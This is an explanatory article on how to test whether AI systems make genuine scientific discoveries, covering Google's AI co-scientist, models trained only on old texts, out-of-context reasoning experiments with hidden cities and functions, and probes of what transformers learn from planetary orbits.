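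Apart from the small models trained specially for the task, the models in all these tests date from early 2025 or before, and several generations have followed. The chance-level scores of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do. Rerunning the old tests would not settle the question, because the BrainBench abstracts from 2023 are now old enough to be in a new model's training data. Luo and colleagues recommend refreshing such benchmarks regularly. Their scoring method also requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which the developers of the leading commercial models generally do not provide in full. Repeating the GPT-4 study may also become impossible, because companies can change or retire a model without notice, as Bickley points out.

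### Google's AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

In all these tests, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers or predicts a number. Google's AI co-scientist instead proposes explanations in its own words. Some of its language-model agents generate hypotheses, others criticise and improve them, and a tournament between the hypotheses ranks them. In early 2025 it became famous for apparently working out an unpublished discovery about bacteria.

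The discovery came from José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London. They study *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium so the DNA can get in. Bacteria carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, which use phages to spread from cell to cell. Capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs) make their own heads but no tails. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, these elements can spread genes for antibiotic resistance and occur in more than 200 species of bacteria.

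That wide range was puzzling because a phage's tail fits only certain bacteria, and the laboratory already knew that cf-PICIs get their tails from "helper" phages, according to the microbiology newsletter *ay ay ay ai*. The elements should therefore have had a narrow range too. After years of experiments, the team found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many different phages, including unrelated ones, and each new kind of tail lets them enter new bacteria.

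Before publishing its results, Penadés's team asked Google's AI co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species. Its top-ranked hypothesis, that they take tails from diverse phages to expand their host range, matched the team's unpublished finding (*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). The co-scientist took two days to answer. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and the company replied that it did not.

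The co-scientist had, however, received a 2023 paper by the same team, according to a New Scientist passage that noggin scratcher quoted on the forum GreaterWrong. The paper covered how this family of elements, the cf-PICIs, "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the team thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later discovered that they can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

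### How to check that nobody had said it

News reports described the hypothesis as a solution to a problem that had taken scientists a decade, and The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, introducing an interview with Penadés and Costa, says that the system reached it "entirely on its own". To check such a claim, it helps to break the answer into parts and look for each part separately:

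| Part of the answer | Available to the system? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs make heads but no tails | Yes, known since 2023 |
| They take tails from phages | Yes, in the 2023 paper |
| They occur in many species of bacteria | Yes, the question implied it |
| Tails from different phages let them enter different species | Not published; the system proposed it |
| They can pick up loose tails outside the cell | Not published; absent from the team's summary of the proposal |

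A search for the complete answer would have found nothing, so the claim of novelty would have seemed sound. A search for its parts shows that they had already been published and that the system needed to add only one step. If cf-PICIs borrow their tails, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter, then elements found in many species probably borrow many kinds of tail.

The step may look easier in hindsight than it was. The team had all the same facts but did not take the step for years, apparently because it assumed that the tails had to come from the same cell. New Scientist suggests that the co-scientist may have succeeded because it missed this apparent limitation. If so, overlooking limitations in this way would produce wrong answers whenever they are real.

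An audit also has to cover everything the system could have used, including its instructions, any papers supplied with them, preprints, theses, conference talks and patents. Google's reply to Penadés was about his unpublished work, but a company can truthfully deny having someone's private files even when its model had access to that person's published papers. Rerunning the system without the 2023 paper would show how much it depended on it. If the hypothesis disappeared or fell far down the ranking, most of the answer had come from that paper.

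Microbiologists who had not heard about the discovery could also serve as a baseline if given the 2023 paper and the same question. If several suggested diverse tails within an afternoon, the system would have saved time but shown no unusual insight. The case for a real contribution would be stronger if none did, even though every fact was already in print.

Scoring needs the same care because the scientists who judged the match knew the right answer, and a hypothesis in ordinary language can seem to match a finding more closely than it does. In a stricter test, researchers would settle the wording of the finding in advance, and outsiders would compare it with a mix of hypotheses without knowing which came from the system. The test would also use many unpublished findings, because a single success, such as C2S-Scale's drug, does not show how often a system is right.

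The team also assessed the rest of the system's top five hypotheses and reports that some of them opened new lines of research in its laboratories. These hypotheses are a better place to look for something nobody had stated, because the team did not already have the answers, but it would have to run experiments before it could check them.

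## Models trained only on older texts

Testing a model on unpublished results requires finding some or waiting for new ones. Researchers can avoid this by training a model only on older texts, such as papers from before 2005, and having it predict later discoveries. Those discoveries are already published, so researchers can score the predictions immediately and repeat the test with other cutoffs. The difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training text and the questions.

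### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Old papers can together imply a discovery that nobody has made. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found one by comparing two sets of medical papers. One set was about Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. These papers reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick and that their platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, clumped together too easily. The other set reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and platelets less likely to clump. The two sets did not cite each other, and Swanson could find no one who had suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another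 disease.

Swanson's method starts with a disease, lists the bodily changes that go with it, and looks for substances that counteract those changes. A computer can do this for every disease, but it will find too many links to check easily. If papers on a disease mention 50 bodily changes and 100 substances affect each one, there are up to 5,000 chains, most of them useless. Developers of such programs have often tested them on papers from before 1986, to see whether they find the fish-oil link. Success is weak evidence that a program works, because a developer who knows the answer can keep adjusting the program until it finds the link.

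### Word vectors and thermoelectric materials

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) tried to predict which compounds scientists would later study as *thermoelectrics*, materials that turn heat into electricity. They tested their predictions against many later findings at once. A program called Word2Vec processed millions of abstracts and gave every word, including each chemical formula, a *vector*, or list of numbers. The program adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words around it, so words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Nobody built any chemistry into the program, but its vectors reflected the structure of the periodic table.

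The team ranked compounds by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the vector for "thermoelectric". For two vectors *u* and *v*,

cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / [√(Σ uᵢ²) × √(Σ vᵢ²)].

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For an invented example, suppose "thermoelectric" is (2, 1, 2), compound A is (1, 2, 2) and compound B is (2, 2, −1). Each vector has length 3, so A's similarity is (2 + 2 + 4)/9, or 0.89, and B's is (4 + 2 − 2)/9, or 0.44. The real vectors have many more components. A compound can score highly even if no abstract mentions it together with thermoelectrics, as long as it shares other words with them, such as the name of a crystal structure. This is close to Swanson's method, except that the links are words instead of bodily changes.

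To test the rankings, the team rebuilt the vectors for a series of past years, each time using only abstracts published before that year. It then took the 50 top-ranked compounds that no abstract had yet linked to thermoelectrics and checked the later literature. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied compound to appear in work on thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random compound with a band gap, a property of semiconductors that most good thermoelectrics share. Much of the eightfold advantage therefore reflects only that semiconductors are good candidates, which every specialist knows.

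A ratio also doesn't show how many predictions came true. If scientists take up 2% of random compounds within five years, eight times that rate is 16%, or eight of the 50. Neither baseline was as good as a materials scientist. A specialist might swap one element in a known thermoelectric for a chemically similar one, and a simple program could do the same. Without a comparison to that method, it is hard to tell how much the vectors had captured beyond the field's usual habits.

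### Predicting what scientists will study

A prediction counts as a success if a later abstract mentions the compound in connection with thermoelectrics, even if the compound performed badly, and as a failure if nobody tested the compound, even if it would have performed superbly. A model could therefore do well just by learning which compounds are becoming popular with researchers.

There is good evidence that this matters. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, gave prediction models information about researchers as well as the content of their papers. This roughly doubled precision (the share of predictions that came true) for energy-related materials, and raised it by 43% for new uses of existing drugs. Who has written about a compound has no effect on how it conducts electricity, but it is a good guide to who might test it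 next. In the later version, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) compared their approach with an exact replication of the word-vector study. They conclude that the models succeed by "predicting human predictions".

Such predictions can still be useful because scientists usually have reasons for choosing a compound, some of them tacit, and a model that forecasts their choices may pick up some of their judgement. But counting later papers cannot show that a model knows something scientists do not. If a model had found a regularity that nobody else had noticed, its best predictions would be compounds that nobody was about to test, and they would count as failures. Jain, a member of the word-vector team, told Berkeley Lab that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". The score instead rewards predicting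 compounds that people were going to study anyway.

Sourati and Evans also tuned their models to produce what they call "alien" hypotheses, which scientists are unlikely to think of for a long time. Later publications are useless for scoring these hypotheses, because the models pick ideas that nobody is likely to publish on soon.

Measuring the property itself is better. Tshitoyan and colleagues partly did this by using quantum mechanics to calculate one component of thermoelectric performance for their top ten predictions. The average was higher than for known thermoelectrics. This is stronger evidence than later papers because the calculation doesn't depend on what anyone chose to study. However, it leaves out how well a compound conducts heat, so a compound with a high value can still be a poor thermoelectric.

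For a full test, researchers could take an old model's 50 top-ranked compounds and pair each with a lower-ranked one that is about as easy to make and that scientists had written about equally often. A laboratory would then measure all 100 without knowing which were top-ranked. If 15 of the top-ranked compounds worked well and only five of the others did, popularity could not explain the difference. Where someone has since measured a whole class of compounds systematically, researchers could score the old model against those measurements without new experiments.

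### Language models with old cutoffs

Unlike the word vectors used to rank compounds, language models can propose explanations, and several groups have trained them on old text alone. Telling a modern model to disregard later events does not work, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which introduces a classical Chinese model, cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that extra training does not remove anachronisms either. These groups therefore train their models from scratch.

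Some of these models come from finance, where a forecast of a crash is worthless if the model has read about the crash. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project in Polish, mentions ChronoGPT, with a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. It also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. These have 4 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 80 billion tokens. A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested how well it anticipates the future by measuring how much later events surprise it:

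bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / (number of bytes in the text).

P is the probability the model gives to a short description of the event. In English, a byte is usually one letter or space, so a score of 1 means the model gave each character a probability of one half on average. The score is related to the perplexity that BrainBench used, but dividing by bytes makes it possible to compare models that split text into different tokens.

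On nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for its own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. A modern model showed no such rise, so the wording of later events does not explain it.

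Levine and colleagues want to find out whether larger models can forecast better. Lower surprise at later events would be ambiguous, however, because a larger model may just be better at predicting how people write about wars and elections. A more informative test would compare the model's surprise at a real event with its surprise at an invented one described in the same vocabulary, such as an election result with the winner and loser swapped.

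They also suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have reported a smaller test, on writing programs in Python, a language created decades after the cutoff. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, and every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. One model, shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

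Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. They may be right, but a program that made small random edits to the examples might also find the answer in 100 attempts. Such a program would be a useful baseline.

### How later facts get into old text

A historical model can learn about later events if documents in its training data are misdated. One version of talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*.

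Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a modern document. A correctly dated book can also be a problem if the scanned copy is a later edition with a new introduction or footnotes. A later introduction to a physics book from 1900 may well explain which of its puzzles turned out to matter, information that must be kept from the model in a discovery test. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

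Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of their own leaks to journals and other series. The library sometimes dates a series by the year it began, so a series that started before 1913 could pass the filter with all its later volumes. As a result, TypewriterLM learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. This kind of error is especially worrying for tests of scientific discovery, because scientists publish most of their findings in journals.

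Later knowledge can also enter when old books are transcribed from paper. Levine's team found that the most accurate programs for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Older programs avoid this but make so many errors that, for the same amount of computing, a model learns only 30% as efficiently from their output as from human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

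Developers also have to teach a historical model to answer questions, usually with help from a modern model. Levine's team used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists, as modern websites often do. TypewriterLM's developers guarded against this by allowing only training answers whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used Claude to write the first thousand questions, which people then checked for knowledge from after the model's period.

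To measure leakage, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events. The table uses their more lenient score, which requires correct information about the event but not the right year:

| Model | Cutoff | Recalled from before the cutoff | Recalled from after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, trained to chat | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, trained to follow instructions | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
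| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM recalls almost nothing from any period, so the test could hardly have detected a leak, even though its result looks the cleanest. TypewriterLM recalls 0.6% of later events and 20.3% of earlier ones. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events (0.6/20.3) were in its training text. The true share may be higher, because leaked events probably appeared there less often, which would make the model less likely to recall them.

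Even a very low rate gives little reassurance about a particular discovery. The events came from Wikipedia's timelines, and the researchers kept only those that a modern model knew, so the test favours famous events over technical ones. A single misdated physics textbook would hardly affect the score but could invalidate a test about physics. Anyone running such a test should also search the training text for words from the later theory and ask the model directly about that theory.

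### Whether a model could reach general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

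Part of general relativity was already in print by 1911. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he published the idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. In 1911 he used this idea to calculate that the Sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). The finished theory gives about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice as much, because it also includes the curving of space by mass.

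This difference is a good way to score the test. A model that only repeats the 1911 paper will answer 0.83, while one that has derived the full theory should get 1.75 and be able to show how. Mercury's orbit, the best-known early evidence for general relativity, would make a worse check because a model could find the right answer in an older paper. Paul Gerber published the correct formula for the orbit's slow rotation in 1898, deriving it from a theory that physicists now reject.

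In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that current language models would fail. The paper distinguishes deduction, which works out the consequences of a rule, from induction, which infers a rule from many examples, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation. On this account, there were too few observations in Einstein's time to reach general relativity by induction. A language model might work out the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions if given them, but it could not come up with them itself.

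That claim is hard to test. Models may have some ability to form new concepts. When AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called it a real conceptual advance, according to 张, but added that the AI was still combining ideas already in the mathematical literature. The most capable models cannot take Hassabis's test because they have all read about general relativity.

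The models that can be tested this way are weak. On a set of harder grade-school science questions, GPT-1900 scored 23.9%, about the score expected from guessing on four-choice questions, and talkie scored 35.6%. The supply of old text also limits how far they can improve. Levine's team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. If such a model failed to find general relativity, the reason might be a lack of training text rather than a limit of language models in general.

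The closest attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who built the GPT-1900 models. Hla gave the models descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and looked for signs of quantum theory or relativity in their answers. He reports that they mostly failed and often just imitated the language of old physics. One of the better answers proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which sounds like Einstein's 1905 explanation that light arrives in separate packets of energy.

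The answer is less impressive because in the late 1890s George Stokes had already explained X-rays as large numbers of irregular pulses, and the model may have applied that idea to ordinary light. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* states that the version on which Hla built the physics models had extra training on physics texts from before 1905, which could have included Max Planck's 1900 work introducing energy quanta. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version and says the standard one contains some data from after 1900. A pulse-like answer from the stricter version would be better evidence.

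### Questions asked with hindsight

Leakage can also come from the person asking the questions. Physics had many unexplained observations in 1900, and part of making the later discoveries was recognising which ones mattered. Someone who asks a model about the photoelectric effect has already picked out one that did. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which contains the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable. By Zahavy's argument, coming up with such an idea is the hardest part of the discovery.

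Researchers could give the model hints in a fixed order and record when it succeeds. They might start with the old literature alone and ask which problems in physics most need a new theory. If the model does not mention gravity, they could point to the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit, then describe Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, and finally state his assumptions and ask for the equations. A model that succeeds only at the last stage can deduce the theory but has not discovered it. People who know the physics of 1911 well could not serve as a baseline, because they already know about general relativity. The best comparison would be a second model given misleading hints of the same length.

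A fair test also needs puzzles that did not lead to a new theory. In the 1840s astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also didn't match predictions, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit took a new law of gravity. A model that always answers "a new law of gravity" would get full marks if researchers asked only about Mercury, even though it would be wrong about Uranus.

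## Laws the experimenters know and the training data never state

Historical language models are hard to test fairly because later facts slip into old books and journals. Experimenters can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They choose a rule, produce examples that obey it, and train a model on the examples without stating the rule. They then have a complete answer key, which researchers lack when they look for a real unstated regularity. Plunkett's group did this on a small scale with invented characters who had hidden preferences about condos.

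### A city known only by a number

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random numbers. Paris became City 50337. They then *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by continuing its training on a small set of examples, each giving the distance or compass direction between a numbered city and another place. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Santiago as about 11,800 km, and another gave its distance to Sydney as 16,900 km.

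A person with a globe could solve this puzzle. The points 11,800 km from Santiago form a circle, and so do the points 16,900 km from Sydney. The two circles cross at two points, and a third distance shows which one is right. The model's task was harder because it received the examples separately, mixed with those for the other four cities, and had to answer questions without any of them in its prompt.

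The team also blocked some shortcuts. The real cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not identify it from its neighbours. Each distance included a random error of up to 200 km, which stopped the model from matching it to a memorised distance. The team used 25,225 examples and repeated the procedure ten times with new numbers.

The fine-tuned models then had to answer questions about the numbered cities without writing out their reasoning. They named the city correctly 56% of the time on average. The team also asked which of five foods was common in the city, and the four wrong options came from nearby countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. No training example had mentioned food, so the models had to link the number to a country and the country to a dish.

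A model might often answer "Paris" just because Paris is famous. To account for this, the team measured how often the models gave each city's name regardless of the number in the question. A model that had learned the five names but not which number belonged to which city would score at most 20% on the naming question.

In another control, the original GPT-3.5 had up to 200 of the distance examples in its prompt, again with no written reasoning, and did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably linked the number to the city during training, rather than working out the city on the spot from remembered examples.

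The method failed for less famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered "Istanbul", even after the team added distances to nearby Turkish cities. Several hundred distances should fix a city's position to within a few tens of kilometres, and Ankara is about 350 km from Istanbul, so the data were sufficient to tell the two apart. The models' existing bias toward the more famous city outweighed the evidence. The team chose its five cities to avoid this problem, so the 56% applies only to favourable cases.

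### Functions and coins

In the same study, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 19 simple functions, each named with six random letters. Every basic example gave one input and the matching output. The team then asked the models to define the functions in Python. The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of knowing *x* + 5. They often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so they had found the kind of rule but not the number in it. They did well on *x* + 883, so a function did not have to be common for them to learn it.

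In the coin task, each example gave the result of one flip. In some training runs a biased coin landed heads 80% of the time, and in others 70%. Telling the two biases apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, because either coin can easily land heads 75 times in 100. The models had 1,500 examples for each coin.

When the team asked whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%, every model favoured 80%, whichever coin it had trained on. But models trained on the 80% coin favoured that answer more strongly, and the difference was large enough for the team to sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly by training coin. This required comparing models trained on different coins. A researcher looking for an unknown law of nature can't make a similar comparison, because they have no second model trained in a world with a different law.

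GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them. On three of them, including the coin task, it was better at stating the hidden rule and applying it to new questions, but no better at predicting new examples of the kind it had trained on.

### Rules wider than the one planted

Treutlein's team wanted to know whether a model can still learn a dangerous fact from hints scattered through its training data after developers delete every explicit statement of it. The team thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with real hazards, which would take much more complex reasoning. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the city test on newer models.

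Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, lists several experiments in which other groups planted different kinds of rule. In one, researchers trained a model to make risky financial choices without using the word "risk", and the model then described itself as risk-loving. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) notes that such self-reports appear only in some circumstances. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites work in which models trained on data showing which sources were right then absorbed more from the reliable ones. Evans, a co-author of the city study, accepts that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model has reasoned or just memorised an answer. Random city numbers and invented function names make memorising much less likely.

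A model may also learn a wider rule than the one the experimenters had in mind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave in general as if it were in the nineteenth century. The examples fitted both a narrow rule about bird names and a broad one about the date, and nothing in them favoured the narrow one. Researchers who tested the model only on birds would have seen it succeed completely without discovering the broader change.

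Models also have trouble using a pattern that first appears in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings defined only in the prompt. The models whose internals they could inspect sometimes represented these meanings but struggled to use them. The best commercial reasoning models could not use such patterns reliably either.

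### Testing what a network assumes

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on orbits generated with Newton's law of gravity. Its mean squared error in predicting planets' positions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that left each planet where it was. To test whether the transformer had learned the mechanics behind the orbits, the team invented the *inductive bias probe*, which trains a network on small new tasks and examines its answers, rather than reading its internal representation as an ordinary probe does.

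A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6 with 8, although many other rules fit those three numbers. Someone who understands Newtonian mechanics should generalize from a few new facts about orbits in ways that depend on the *state* of the system, which consists of the planets' masses, positions and velocities.

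The simplest version of the test uses a walker on a row of five squares. The network's training data are lists of moves (left, right or stay), always starting from square 1, and the state is the walker's current square. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on square 2. The test has four steps:

1. Train the network to predict the next move.
2. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final square.
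3. Have the network label new lists of moves.
4. Repeat with 100 random labellings, starting from a fresh copy of the network each time.

If the network keeps track of the walker's square, two lists that end on the same square should get the same label. Lists that end on different squares should often get different labels. The team therefore calculated two scores:

respecting state = P(same label | same square)

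distinguishing state = P(different labels | different squares)

The team rescaled both scores so that 0 means the labels carry no information about the square and 1 is perfect. A network that gave every list the same label would get a perfect first score but fail the second. The transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top-rated move was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

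The team also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, while a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Its original task required only the legal moves, so it had little need to track the whole board.

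Despite the low scores, the network appears to have learned something useful about the board. The team also fine-tuned both transformers to predict which colour had more discs. The one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other.

For planets, the state consists of continuous quantities, so the test measures whether similar states get similar answers. The team fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks, each using a simple formula to calculate answers from the state, and compared it with a program that received the state directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

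### Five laws of gravity

Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. To find the law behind the fine-tuned orbit network's force predictions, Vafa's team used *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Here the program could combine the masses and the distance by addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. These are the formulas it found, leaving out constant multipliers:

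| Source of the predictions | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the network's formulas contains both masses. Three omit distance, so under those laws the force on a planet would be the same whether it was near its sun or far away.

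Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even if the numbers are mostly noise, so the network probably does not compute cosines of cosines. The table is better evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than that they followed these five. To check the method, the team applied it to a program that predicted the force from the two most similar known states, and the search found Newton's law in all five samples. But that program received the true masses and distances, whereas the network had to infer what it could from positions.

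A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so a planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from its orbit. This is a serious disadvantage because the force depends on that mass. The team partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In principle, the network could use these to set the scale and then predict the other forces from distance alone.

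The team also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths do reveal their masses. The network still did badly on the inductive bias probe. Symbolic regression gave the force as m₁/e^r, which at least falls with distance but doesn't follow an inverse square. When the distance goes from 5 to 10 units, Newton's force drops to a quarter of its value, while the force from this formula drops to less than 1%.

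The team also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked them to predict the force at the other positions. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, even though all three models could surely have recited Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

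### Training choices that bring out the force

Liu and colleagues blamed part of this failure on dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They found that the trained network had only partly learned the order of the bins. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately, and so cannot calculate a force that depends on distance.

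More data would help, but finer bins need more of it. In experiments with simple waves, Liu's group found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With very large amounts of data, the improvement was slower than this formula predicts.

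Vafa's team had found that continuous coordinates worked less well than bins. Liu's group found that small errors built up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network more robust to its own errors, and continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins.

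Even then, the network represented force precisely only when it received just the last two positions. Newtonian mechanics helps to explain why. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last movement, so its next position would be 2 × current − previous. Gravity accounts for the difference between that point and the planet's actual next position. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to calculate the acceleration, or something equivalent to it, to predict the next one. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve.

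The experimenters chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law requires two. Liu and colleagues describe this choice as a general assumption that the near future depends on the recent past, and it does not include the inverse-square law. But a different law might need one position or ten, and someone who did not know the law could not choose the right number in advance. Picking the number that gives the best predictions would not have worked here, because that method favours long histories.

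The new task was also easier because every simulated sun pulled with the same strength, whereas in Vafa's simulations the heaviest suns could have ten times the mass of the lightest. The experiment therefore did not test whether the network had learned how force depends on mass.

The two groups also tested for different things. Liu's group tested whether a probe could read the force from the network's internal representation, while Vafa's tested whether the network relied on the state when it learned something new. In Liu's experiments, probes could read both the force and the dimensions of the ellipse at least fairly well from either network, so being able to read a quantity did not show that the network used it to make predictions.

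A better test is to change the internal quantity and see whether the predictions change as they should. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study that used two correlational tests and two causal ones. It found that a transformer trained on oscillating systems computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool that physicists also use to calculate how such systems change over time.

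Researchers can also build more of the physics into the network. Vafa and colleagues cite a study that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. This can work well when scientists know part of a theory and want the rest, but helps less when they do not know what kind of law to expect.

### From planted rules to unknown ones

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa suggests that a model's success on problems with known answers could give people more confidence in it on problems where nobody knows the answer. Chemists similarly add a known amount of a substance to a sample to check that an instrument detects it.

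Experimenters can use planted rules to measure how often a test detects a rule that exists and how often it reports one that doesn't. Suppose a test detects 80 of 100 planted rules and also reports a rule in 5 of 100 data sets that contain none. If one real data set in ten contains an unstated regularity, then among 1,000 data sets the test will find 80 of the 100 regularities and raise 45 false alarms, so about 64% of its reports will be correct.

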